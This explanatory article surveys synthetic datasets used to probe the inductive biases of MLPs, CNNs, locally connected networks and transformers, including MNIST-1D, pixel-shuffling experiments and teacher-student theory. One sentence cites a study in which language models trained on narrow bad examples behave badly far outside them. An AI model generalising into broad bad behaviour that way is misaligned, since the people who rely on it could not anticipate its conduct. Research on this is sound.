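# Synthetic datasets for testing inductive biases in neural networks, and whether they show anything new

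## What is an inductive bias, and why study it with invented data?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6 continues with 8 if the rule is "add two" and with 2 if the rule is "repeat these three numbers". Both rules fit the three numbers, so someone who answers 8 is relying on a preference that came from outside the data.

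A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and gradually changes them until the formula gives the right answers on a training set, a collection of inputs with the correct answers (labels) attached. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training. A network that does well on the test set is said to generalise. Researchers usually create both sets by randomly splitting one pool of data. They can also make the test set differ from the training set on purpose, which is often more useful for studying inductive bias. If two rules agree on all the training data, only inputs where they disagree can show which one the network learned.

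Definitions of inductive bias vary a little. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, use the term for the assumptions about a task that are built into the architecture and the training algorithm. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, count every factor other than the data, including the network's starting weights. So a bias can come from the architecture (how the formula is laid out), the optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights) or the initialisation (the starting weights).

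Three architectures come up again and again in this field.

In a fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in a layer receives every input, each through a separate weight. The design does not specify that point 3 of a signal is next to point 4, so shuffling the points of every signal in the same way would not affect how well the network learns.

A convolutional network, or CNN, slides a small filter along the input and applies the same weights at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby points are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Researchers call such assumptions spatial priors.

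A transformer, the design behind today's language models, splits its input into pieces and computes for each piece a weighted mixture of the others, with weights that depend on what the pieces contain. On its own, this computation doesn't take the order of the pieces into account, so designers add a code for position to each one.

### A bump on the left

A small example shows how an architecture can affect which rule a network learns. Each signal has eight points and is flat except for a bump two points wide. The network has to tell whether the bump climbs gradually (1, then 2) or abruptly (2, then 1). The bump is always in the left half of the signal during training and always in the right half during testing.

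| | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 2 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| | 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 2 1 0 0 |
| | 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 2 1 0 |

Many rules get all four training signals right, and the training set gives no reason to choose one over another. A shape rule outputs "gradual" if the steepest climb between neighbouring points is 1 and "abrupt" if it is 2. It also gets all four test signals right. A left-half rule outputs "gradual" if the first four points are 0 1 2 0 or 0 0 1 2, and "abrupt" otherwise. The first four points of every test signal are zero, so this rule always outputs "abrupt" and gets two of the four right. A third rule gives the same output as the shape rule when the pattern is in the left half and the opposite output when it is in the right half, so it gets every test signal wrong.

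A CNN can learn the shape rule if its filter is two points wide and its last step keeps only the largest filter output (global max pooling). With the weights −1 and +1, the filter computes the climb from each point to the next, and the largest climb is enough to apply the shape rule. Training might find a different filter, but any rule this network can express gives the same answer when the bump slides from points 2 and 3 to points 6 and 7. So if the network fits the training set, it must also get the test set right.

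An MLP with enough units can also express the shape rule, but training does not produce it. In each training step, a first-layer weight changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. Points 5 to 8 are zero in every training signal, so the weights on those points keep their random starting values. All the non-zero values in a test signal are on these points, so the trained part of the network receives numbers produced by untrained weights. Since the weights on points 5 and 6 were drawn from the same random distribution, the pair 1 2 is as likely to get the answer "gradual" as the pair 2 1. Averaged over many random starts, test accuracy is therefore one half. If training also uses weight decay, a common practice that shrinks idle weights towards zero, the network drifts towards a rule of the left-half kind, which gives every test signal the same answer.

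Mitchell and Bowers (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*. They trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers from input to output. The training set held the sixteen even numbers, which all end in 0, and the test set held the odd ones. Over 100 runs, a fully connected network and a convolutional network both reached 100% in training. On the odd numbers, the convolutional network scored 100% and the fully connected one 12%. The fully connected network can compute every function the convolutional one can, so it could have represented the copying rule, but training led it to a different one.

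Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a version with pictures in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected network to separate stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The task could be solved by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the class.

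The CNN's success in the bump example depends on more than convolution. Convolution is equivariant, meaning that when the input shifts, the filter outputs shift with it, but later layers may still treat the shifted outputs differently. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained several well-known CNNs on images at one spot of a black canvas and then tested them on the same images elsewhere. Without earlier training, the standard AlexNet and VGG16 networks performed at chance. Adding a layer that averages over all positions raised VGG16's accuracy to about 98%, but ResNet-50, which has such a layer by design, still failed.

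A CNN can also use the borders of its input to detect position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that a one-layer CNN with global max pooling used edge effects to tell perfectly whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. In an eight-point signal, every position is close to an edge. A filter three points wide, run without padding, would cover the pattern 0 0 1 for some positions of the gradual bump but not for the leftmost one. The claim that CNNs ignore position therefore holds only for some CNNs on some inputs.

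### The optimiser and the starting weights

Networks with the same architecture can learn quite different rules, so an account of inductive bias has to cover more than architecture.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer CNN repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the size of the random starting weights. With small steps and plain stochastic gradient descent, which nudges the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, every version got more than 99.5% of the training set right. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, and training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. The gap was only 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, and a well-tuned version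 of stochastic gradient descent removed it. The large effect therefore depends on a deliberately unfavourable training recipe, but it shows that networks with the same architecture can all fit the training data and still differ widely in test accuracy.

Optimisers also differ in the kind of solution they reach. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small MLP on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They repeated this with three optimisers, starting from the same weights each time. With Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how weights interact, the network's internal representation occupied fewer dimensions and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks than with the other two. They present this as an illustration, closer to a thought experiment than a full study.

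Bencomo and colleagues asked whether good starting weights can substitute for architecture. In one of their tasks, a network sees five labelled objects and has to work out a concept such as "red and small". From random starting weights, a CNN reached 71.7% and an MLP 63.5%. After the researchers tuned the starting weights and step sizes on many related tasks, the scores rose to 84.2% and 82.3%, which removed most of the CNN's lead. On problems far from those used for the tuning, every architecture did badly. A claim such as "MLPs lack a spatial bias" therefore applies to MLPs with ordinary random starting weights and an ordinary optimiser.

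Some of the interest in inductive biases comes from AI safety. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can do equally well on the training set while computing their answers in different ways, and so behave differently in new situations. Most current methods for making AI systems behave as intended work by shaping the training data. If several rules fit the data, the inductive bias determines which one the system learns.

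### Why real data make a poor instrument

Many people study inductive biases on photographs or text, but in real data many features vary together. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify cows well there but not in other settings. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. In both cases researchers discovered the problem afterwards. Nobody had a list of the features in the data or a measure of how closely each one agreed with the label.

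The true rule is also unknown. No one can write down what makes an array of pixels a cat, which is why people use machine learning to recognize one. Without the true rule, it is hard to say how far a network's rule departs from it, or in which direction.

Researchers can also rarely change just one property of natural data at a time. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how language models pick up harmful behaviour, points out that the similarity of two topics, the similarity of two tasks, the difficulty of a task and the model's earlier training are hard to separate in natural language, whereas the designer of an artificial dataset can set each one independently.

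Comparisons between large models are also noisy. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, reports that for language models of 1.3 billion parameters, a typical size for academic work, a different random start or data order can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%. The gains researchers hope to detect are often about 2%. Bigger experiments help only partly. In Part 4.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and some differences between architectures became measurable. But no model reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question (Ann was born in 1987, Bob was born in the same year as Ann, when was Bob born?), so the experiment could not rank architectures on that skill. A single run at the largest size cost roughly $100,000.

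Another problem with well-known real datasets is that a language model may already have been trained on them. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 classic data tables with every example of one class removed, and asked it to classify the missing examples. A system that learns only from the table must score zero, because the correct label never occurs in it. The model recovered the original labels of the iris and breast cancer datasets almost perfectly because it had memorized them.

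### Three kinds of artificial data

A synthetic dataset avoids these problems because a written procedure, called the generator, produces it. The generator has adjustable settings, such as signal length, noise level, and how often a feature agrees with the label. The researcher knows the rule, can change one setting without changing the others, and can produce as many new examples as the experiment needs.

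Some datasets are fully procedural, with both inputs and labels computed from scratch. Examples include the bump signals and MNIST-1D, a set of 40-point signals that Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, designed to separate models with spatial biases from models without them. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares MLPs with transformers on a more abstract task, noisy k-parity. The generator picks half of d positions once and keeps them hidden, then draws random strings of d bits. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the hidden positions, and 0 otherwise. With d = 6 and hidden positions 1, 4 and 5, the string 1 0 1 1 0 0 has two ones at those positions, so its label is 0. The generator then keeps each label with probability α and flips it otherwise.

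Lowering α makes the feature less reliable, and raising d makes it harder to find, since there are 20 ways to choose half of 6 positions and 184,756 ways to choose half of 20. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a different generator, also designed to set a feature's reliability and its ease of extraction separately.

In teacher-student data, the labels are the outputs of another network, called the teacher. The researcher fixes the teacher's weights, feeds it random inputs, and trains a student network to reproduce its outputs. Mori and Weber use a small CNN as the teacher and compare two students: a CNN, and a network with equally small filters but separate weights at each position. They can set the width of the teacher's filter, the correlation between positions, and the amount of noise in the labels. Because the inputs follow a simple distribution and the labeling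 rule is itself a network, they can derive equations for the whole course of learning, which would be infeasible for photographs.

Researchers make semi-synthetic data by altering or combining real examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses Colored-MNIST and Patched-MNIST, which add a colour or a small patch that correlates with the label to real handwritten digits, giving networks a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. The researcher controls the planted feature, but the images' other features remain as entangled as before.

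Allen-Zhu compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics, which reveal a principle by removing whatever obscures it. The comparison is good up to a point, but a vacuum chamber removes air from a world that already exists, while a designer of synthetic data also builds the world. Mori and Weber's teacher network is convolutional, so their convolutional student has the symmetry of the task built into it. They say so openly, and they study how much that helps and when. In other work the designer's influence is harder to see. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* supports its artificial dataset partly by showing that it reproduces a pattern familiar from real language models, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour far outside it. Such a match is a reason to take a dataset seriously, unless someone adjusted the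 generator until the match appeared, in which case it may show only that the adjustment worked.

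## How is such a dataset built?

MNIST-1D is a good worked example because its generator is only about 150 lines of code and its designer was open about its purpose. Greydanus built it to replace MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, that many researchers use as a first test of a new method. Almost every method does well on MNIST. Logistic regression, a linear model that adds up weighted pixels, classifies 94% of the test images correctly, and MLPs and CNNs both exceed 99%. These scores are too close to 100% for anyone to measure how much a CNN's spatial priors contribute.

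The project's README, archived in Ecosyste.ms' *mnist1d* entry, gives four aims. The dataset should separate models, especially those with spatial biases from those without. Its examples should be small, so that experiments run quickly. Researchers should be able to change it more easily than a fixed set of images, for instance by adding noise. It should also somewhat resemble a real task, such as reading digits.

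Greydanus defends using such a small dataset by comparing it to fruit flies. Flies breed within days and cost almost nothing to keep, so geneticists worked out much of their science on flies and other simple organisms long before the Human Genome Project. Greydanus argues that MNIST has served the same purpose in machine learning, where convolutional networks, the Adam optimiser and several other standard tools started out as MNIST experiments, and researchers scaled them up once they worked. Greydanus wants researchers to isolate a cause in a small, controlled setting before studying it in a large one. Experiments on MNIST-1D, including one on double descent, typically take between a minute and an hour.

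### From twelve points to forty

The MNIST-1D generator starts from ten handmade templates, one for each digit. Each template is a list of 12 numbers that looks roughly like the digit when plotted as a line. The generator then distorts the template at random, and the kind and amount of distortion determine which models do well. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) lists the default settings.

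**Padding.** The generator adds between 36 and 60 zeros after the template, which makes a signal of 48 to 72 points. Every signal ends up with 40 points, so the padding also determines the digit's width, which ranges from 10 points with the least padding to just under 7 with the most. This variation makes the task harder for every model, because weights that match a wide 3 match a narrow one less well.

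Next, the generator shifts the pattern by up to 48 points, and points that fall off one end come back at the other. This step probably causes more of the difference in the models' performance than any other. The bumps in the eight-point example show why it is so hard for a linear model.

Suppose a bump can start at any of the eight points, wrapping round at the end. A linear classifier multiplies the value at each point by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Over the eight positions, the gradual and abrupt bumps each put a 1 on every point once and a 2 on every point once, so the average total is the same for both shapes, whatever the weights are. No linear classifier can get every signal right, because all the gradual totals would have to be on one side of the threshold and all the abrupt totals on the other, which would make the averages differ. The digits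 in MNIST-1D can differ in overall height as well as in shape, which gives a linear model some information to use, but not much.

An MLP can represent a separate rule for each position, so in principle it can handle the shift, but it has too few examples to learn from. The default training set has 4,000 signals, or about 400 per digit. Spread over 48 shifts, that leaves roughly eight examples of each digit at each shift, and those eight also differ in width, height and noise. What the MLP learns at one shift helps a little at neighbouring shifts, where the digit covers many of the same points, but nothing in its design transfers that learning to the other end of the signal. In a CNN, every 3 in the training set adjusts the same filters, wherever it appears in the signal.

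**Scaling.** The generator multiplies the pattern by a random factor, so the height of a peak alone no longer identifies a digit. This makes the task harder without obviously favouring any of the models.

The dataset has two kinds of noise. White noise, which is independent from point to point, has a scale of only 0.02 and hardly matters. The other kind has a scale of 0.25 and is smoothed with a Gaussian filter of width 2, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. Neighbouring points then rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels do in photographs. The smoothed noise forms small bumps that can activate the same network filters as part of a digit, and it gives a flexible network plenty of random detail to memorise.

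To **shear** the signal, the generator adds a straight slope, so one end lies higher than the other. A CNN can remove the slope with a single three-weight filter. With weights of −1, 2 and −1, the filter outputs zero on any straight line, so it responds only where the signal bends. A linear model or an MLP can also cancel the slope, but it has to learn a combination of weights across all 40 points.

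**Downsampling.** Finally, the generator reduces the signal to 40 points, mainly to save computation. The default dataset has 4,000 training and 1,000 test signals, for a total of 200,000 numbers, compared with about 55 million in MNIST.

Unlike the bump example, MNIST-1D generates its training and test signals with the same procedure, so an MLP is trained on some digits at every position that appears in the test. The dataset measures how efficiently a model learns from limited examples, which is less demanding than testing whether it can extend a rule to positions absent from training.

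### The benchmark

Greydanus and Kobak compared logistic regression, an MLP, a CNN and a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is a network that reads the signal one point at a time and updates an internal memory with the same weights at each step. They also tested a person. Guessing would score about 10%.

| | Logistic regression | MLP | CNN | GRU | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
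| MNIST-1D | 32% | 68% | 94% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32% | 68% | 56% | 57% | about 30% |

The accuracies are the same in the 2020 and 2024 versions of the work. The 2024 paper adds the spread over three training runs, which is about 2 percentage points for each of the three neural networks on the ordinary signals. With so few runs, the CNN's 3-point lead over the GRU is not secure, but its 26-point lead over the MLP is.

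The 2024 paper also reports that the MLP, the CNN and the GRU all reached 100% on the training set, an addition that matters more for the study of inductive bias. Because all three fitted the training data, the gap between them on new signals is a difference in inductive bias in the strict sense. Logistic regression never fitted the training set, so its 32% mostly reflects what a linear model can't express. The first row of models in a benchmark like this can therefore mix up failure to fit the training data with failure to generalize from it.

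Greydanus and Kobak also plotted both datasets with t-SNE, which places similar examples close together in two dimensions. The MNIST digits formed ten clear clusters, which means a classifier could do well just by finding the most similar training image. MNIST-1D showed few clusters. Two signals of the same digit can have very different values at each point if the digit is in a different position, and in this respect MNIST-1D is closer to photographs than MNIST is.

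The human score helps check whether networks do well by exploiting a statistical quirk that the designer overlooked, as they sometimes do on artificial data. If a person can do the task by looking at the shapes, and makes similar mistakes, a quirk is a less likely explanation. One of the two authors studied the training set and then classified 500 test signals. Both the author and the CNN made most of their errors on 2s and 7s, and neither made any on 3s and 6s. That is mildly reassuring, but it comes from one person who helped develop the dataset. A score of 96% on 500 signals can vary by about one point through chance alone, so the result doesn't establish that people beat CNNs at this task.

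### Shuffling the points

A high score for the CNN alone doesn't show that its spatial priors are responsible, because CNNs and MLPs also differ in other ways, such as the number of weights. Greydanus and Kobak therefore shuffled the 40 points of every signal in the same random order and retrained the models. Shuffling separates neighbouring points but keeps all the information, since anyone who knew the order could undo it.

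The CNN dropped from 94% to 56% and the GRU from 91% to 57%, while the MLP stayed at 68%. Why did the CNN fall 12 points below the MLP, when losing useful spatial structure might be expected only to bring it down to the MLP's level?

The bumps help again. Put the eight points in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 6, 4, 7, 8. The four training signals become:

| Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|
| 0 2 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 2 0 0 0 0 |
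| 0 1 0 0 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 0 1 0 0 |

After the shuffle, a filter two points wide never covers the 1 and the 2 together. As it slides along any of these signals, it covers the pairs 0 1, 1 0, 0 2, 2 0 and 0 0, in some order. If the network keeps only the largest output of each filter, it gets the same numbers from all four signals. It then can't tell gradual from abrupt even on the training set, because the assumptions that let it solve the original task now discard the information it needs. The MLP fits these signals as easily as before.

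Practical CNNs are less extreme because they have several layers, and many keep some record of where a filter responded, so later layers can combine distant points. But they still have to use the same filter at every position, even though shuffling makes a pair of neighbouring points mean something different at each one. An MLP can learn different weights for each position.

Researchers already knew about this effect from real images. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) shuffled the pixels of three standard image collections. On CIFAR-10, the CNN's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, while the MLP scored 59.3% before and after. The CNN fell from 94.3% to 89.6% on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and from 99.5% to 98.2% on MNIST. After shuffling, the CNN scored slightly below the MLP each time.

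Ivan's MLP was the CNN without its convolutional layers, so comparing the two shows the effect of those layers unusually clearly. They lowered accuracy on shuffled images. Ivan also replaced the convolutional layers with two layers of dilated filters, which skip pixels and so cover a wider area with the same number of weights. This network reached 62% on shuffled CIFAR-10, slightly above the MLP. Part of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the narrowness of the original filters, as expected if shuffling turns relations between neighbouring pixels into relations between distant ones.

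The CNN trained on shuffled images was still well above the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, because shuffling preserves the differences between classes. Ivan found that, with or without shuffling, the network did best on ships and cars and most often confused cats with dogs.

### What follows from the design alone

Some of these results were predictable without an experiment. The order of the points doesn't affect an MLP's expected score, because any set of random starting weights is as likely as the same set reordered to match the shuffle. The two scores of 68% therefore confirm that the code works but show nothing new about MLPs.

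The dataset was also designed to favor the CNN, so a reader who knows the generator could have predicted that the CNN would win. According to the README, researchers can choose large values for padding and shift to study the advantage of a model that handles shifts well. With the shift set to zero, each digit would always start in the same place, and the gap between the MLP and the CNN should be much smaller.

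The size of the advantage was harder to predict. No one could tell from the templates or the settings that an MLP would get 68% and not 45% or 85%, or that a GRU, which has no local filters, would come within a few percentage points of the CNN. The shuffled CNN's deficit of 12 percentage points also had to be measured, and it is much larger than the 2 percentage points or less in Ivan's experiments on images. But these numbers depend on the settings as much as on the models. The CNN beat the MLP by 26 percentage points on 4,000 signals with shifts of up to 48 points. More training signals would give the MLP more examples of each digit at each position, so its score should rise.

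### Newer networks on the same signals

In February 2026, Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, in *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset*, added residual, dilated and temporal convolutional networks to the benchmark and compared them with the original four models after 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 training steps. A residual network has connections that skip some layers and add their input to a later output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A dilated network uses filters that skip points. A temporal convolutional network normally combines both ideas and computes each output only from the current and earlier points.

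The dilated and temporal networks had the highest accuracy at every stage. They approached or passed the human score of 96% within 1,000 steps and were close to 100% after 2,000. The residual network came third, ahead of the original CNN and the GRU. The simpler models, logistic regression and the MLP, barely improved after 2,000 steps. Accuracy on MNIST-1D can therefore exceed the original CNN's 94%, and the dataset can still separate some convolutional networks, although the best ones have little room to improve.

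Beebe and colleagues attribute the two best results to an ability to capture long-range patterns, which they trace to dilation. The networks they describe don't fit that explanation very well. In the temporal network's main layers, the filters are three points wide, with one point of padding on each side, and the output is as long as the input. This is only possible if the filters skip no points, which means they aren't dilated. Because the padding is symmetrical, each output depends on both earlier and later points. The temporal network is in effect a deeper residual network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting.

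The dilated network does skip points, but not very far. Each of its three layers widens the view by four points, so a unit in the last layer covers 13 points, compared with 15 in the residual network. A digit is only 7 to 10 points wide. All three designs then average each filter's output over the whole signal, which discards most of the information about position. It seems at least as likely that they do well because they can take in an entire digit and then ignore where it was. That wouldn't explain why the residual network came third, and because the networks differ in depth, dropout and resolution, the ranking can't show which explanation is right.

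The study also repeats the shuffling result incorrectly, as a loss of accuracy across all models, although the MLP and logistic regression lost none. It reports no shuffled runs for the new networks. Training each of these networks with and without the final averaging, on signals with different maximum shifts, would test more directly why they perform better, and would take little compute on a dataset this small.

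## How can synthetic data isolate the assumptions built into convolutional networks?

Unlike an MLP, a CNN uses small filters (locality) and applies the same ones at every position (weight sharing). It also usually has more layers (depth). Shuffling the points of MNIST-1D showed that the CNN's advantage depended on spatial order, but shuffling makes both locality and weight sharing useless, so it can't show how much each contributed.

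To separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, researchers add a locally connected network (LCN) to the comparison. It has the small windows of a CNN but separate weights for every window. A two-point window fits in seven places on an eight-point signal, so a CNN with one filter has 2 weights, an LCN has 14, and a fully connected layer (as in an MLP) with seven units has 56. Comparing a CNN with an LCN isolates the effect of weight sharing, and comparing an LCN with an MLP isolates the effect of locality.

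On the eight-point bump signals, small windows alone would not help, because a locally connected network's weights over the right half would stay untrained, just as an MLP's do. How much small windows and weight sharing each help depends on the task, and researchers can control this through the data generator.

### One shared filter or many separate ones

In Mori and Weber's teacher-student study, from October 2026, the students are a CNN and an LCN. Each input is a ring of P positions with D random numbers at each position. The teacher slides one filter around the ring, passes each of the P outputs through an S-shaped function and adds the results. The CNN learns one filter that it applies at every position, while the LCN learns a separate filter for each position. Every training step uses a new example, so neither student can memorise the data, and the number of steps equals the number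 of examples.

When the positions are independent, the LCN goes through exactly the same sequence of errors as the CNN but takes P times as many steps. With four positions, the LCN takes 4,000 steps to reach the error that the CNN reaches in 1,000. This is because each example corrects the CNN's shared filter once from each of the P positions, but corrects each LCN filter only from its own position.

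This result follows from the construction. Mori and Weber derived equations for both students and showed that stretching time by a factor of P turns one set into the other. Earlier proofs had already given savings of about this size as bounds or approximate rates. Unexpectedly, the match is exact in the limit of infinite D, even when the steps are large enough for the randomness of individual examples to affect learning. Simulations with D = 1,000 already follow the predicted curves.

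Mori and Weber also varied the width of the CNN student's filter. The student needs a number of examples proportional to D when its filter is as wide as the teacher's, and about D log D when its filter is wider. If the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers two, the student can copy the teacher's weights into either slot and leave the other empty. Both solutions are perfect because the filter visits every position. Early in training the student mixes the two, and its error stops falling. A chance imbalance in the starting weights, of size about 1/√D, then grows exponentially until one solution dominates, so the delay is proportional to log D. Mori and Weber found this by solving their equations numerically and did not prove it. The increase in examples is small, since log D only doubles when D goes from a thousand to a million.

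Different parts of a photograph tend to look alike, so the researchers next gave every pair of positions a correlation c. The P-fold rule fails under this correlation. In one comparison with P = 4, c = 0.5 and noise-free labels, the LCN learned faster than the CNN even without rescaling time.

Noise in the labels makes matters worse for the CNN. With a constant step size, neither student's error ever settles at zero, and for small steps the formulas give the size of what remains. If the teacher's weights have unit size, the CNN's remaining error is larger than the LCN's by a factor of

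1 + (P − 1) c √3 / √(4 − c²),

which is 3.2 for six positions and c = 0.5. An error in the CNN's filter repeats at every position. If the inputs at those positions are similar, the resulting mistakes tend to have the same sign and add up. The LCN's filters have independent errors, which partly cancel.

That comparison uses the same step size for both students, which puts the CNN at a disadvantage. When Mori and Weber tuned the step size for each student and each length of training, the LCN did better only when training was short or correlations were strong, and the CNN did better in longer runs. Correlation therefore seems to delay the benefit of weight sharing more than remove it. A reader who knew the teacher was a CNN could have guessed that a CNN student would do well, but probably not that correlation could reverse the ranking. The generator simplifies photographs in an important way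 by giving every pair of positions the same correlation, however far apart they are.

### A task built to separate three architectures

Mori and Weber left out fully connected networks. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, designed a task on which a CNN, an LCN and a fully connected network provably need very different numbers of examples. The input has 4d independent random points, grouped into neighbouring pairs (a, b), with d pairs in each half. The target is

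y = (1/d) × (sum of a² − b² over the left half) × (sum of a² − b² over the right half).

For example, when d = 2 and the input is 2 1 1 0 1 0 2 1, the left half gives 3 + 1 = 4, the right half gives 1 + 3 = 4, and y is ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. Wang and Wu also cap very large outputs. The formula applies the same operation to every pair, which suits weight sharing, and combines only neighbours at the first stage, which suits small filters.

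Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they proved the following.

| Architecture | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| CNN | log² d is enough |
| LCN | at least d, and d is enough |
| Fully connected network | at least d² |

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose someone swaps a and b in the first pair throughout the training set. The LCN has separate weights for those two points, and their starting values come from the same distribution, so training proceeds as before with the two sets of weights exchanged. Nothing in the network favours a² − b² over b² − a². The LCN therefore has to learn the order separately for each of the 2d pairs, which takes a number of examples proportional to d. A CNN uses one filter for all the pairs, so it has to learn the order only once.

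A fully connected network has far more symmetry. With Gaussian starting weights and stochastic gradient descent, training works equally well under any rotation of the whole 4d-dimensional input. Specifying a rotation takes about 8d² numbers, which is where the d² comes from.

Wang and Wu say that they designed the target to make these symmetries determine the number of examples, so the ranking is a theorem about a task built to produce it. The theorem shows that locality and weight sharing can each reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly d, but not how often they do. The minimum numbers of examples apply to networks trained with ordinary optimisers, while the numbers proved sufficient assume that training finds the best network under a penalty on large weights. Ordinary training may not find it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a CNN trained in the usual way needs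 only log² d examples.

How many fewer examples a CNN needs depends on the task. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) hid a signal in one of k patches, each containing d numbers. They proved that a CNN needs on the order of k + d examples, a locally connected network (LCN) at least kd, and a fully connected network at least k²d. Ignoring constants, with 10 patches of 100 numbers, the CNN needs about 110 examples, the LCN at least 1,000, and the fully connected network at least 10,000.

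On photographs, the benefit is split much less evenly between locality and weight sharing, with most of it coming from locality. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, trained a CNN with eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, then removed its weight sharing, and then its locality as well. After 400 passes through the data, accuracy was 88.8% for the original network, 86.1% without weight sharing, and 64.8% without either. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, removing weight sharing made no measurable difference. These are accuracies at a fixed training-set size, so they aren't directly comparable with the theorems.

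One possible reason is that the main object in these pictures is usually near the centre, so a network loses little by learning separate filters for different positions. This would be hard to test on CIFAR-10, where position varies together with everything else. In MNIST-1D, researchers can test it by changing one setting, the maximum shift.

### Small filters that nobody built in

*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) presents a dataset on which a fully connected network learns small filters, so locality doesn't have to come from the architecture.

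Their generator starts with a grid of Gaussian random numbers, z, in which nearby values are similar. It then computes each pixel as

x = ψ(gz) / Z(g).

Here ψ is an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1, g is the gain, and Z(g) rescales the pixels so that their variance is always 1. If the gain is small, ψ is nearly linear over the range of gz, so the image is a blurry Gaussian pattern. If the gain is large, most pixels end up close to one of the two extremes, so the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp edges.

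The network had to distinguish two classes of image that differed in correlation length, which is roughly how far apart two pixels can be and still resemble each other. The images were 28 pixels wide, and the correlation lengths were 2.8 and 5.6 pixels. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units classified more than 98% of the images correctly. About half of its units ended up with large weights in one small region of the image and almost none elsewhere. The other units had wave-like patterns of weights covering the whole image.

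To measure how localised a unit's weights were, Ingrosso and Goldt divided the sum of their fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for the localised units and stayed near zero for the rest. The localised filters covered the image between them. In a one-dimensional version of the task, the localised filters closely resembled those of a CNN trained on the same data. The fully connected network had learned many similar filters at different positions, although its design did not tie their weights together.

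The researchers then replaced the images in each class with Gaussian images that had the same mean and pixel covariance as the originals. The network scored slightly lower on these images, and none of its filters became localised.

This is a negative control, a version of the dataset with the supposed cause removed, on which the effect should vanish. The architecture, optimiser and task stayed the same, and in both datasets nearby pixels were correlated and no position was special. These shared factors therefore cannot be enough to produce localised filters, even together. The cause must involve something that a covariance does not capture, such as the sharp edges.

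Ingrosso and Goldt calculated the covariance of the finished images and gave the control images the same covariance. Using z itself as the control would have been easier, but the datasets would then have differed in two ways, because ψ changes the correlations between pixels as well as adding edges.

The localised filters were surprising because fully connected networks trained to classify photographs had not developed them without special techniques. Ingrosso and Goldt partly explained the filters with a simplified one-unit model. Its learning equation has one part that depends on covariances and another that depends on the fourth-order cumulant, which measures relations among four pixels at a time and is zero for Gaussian data. When they deleted the cumulant part, the weights stayed spread out.

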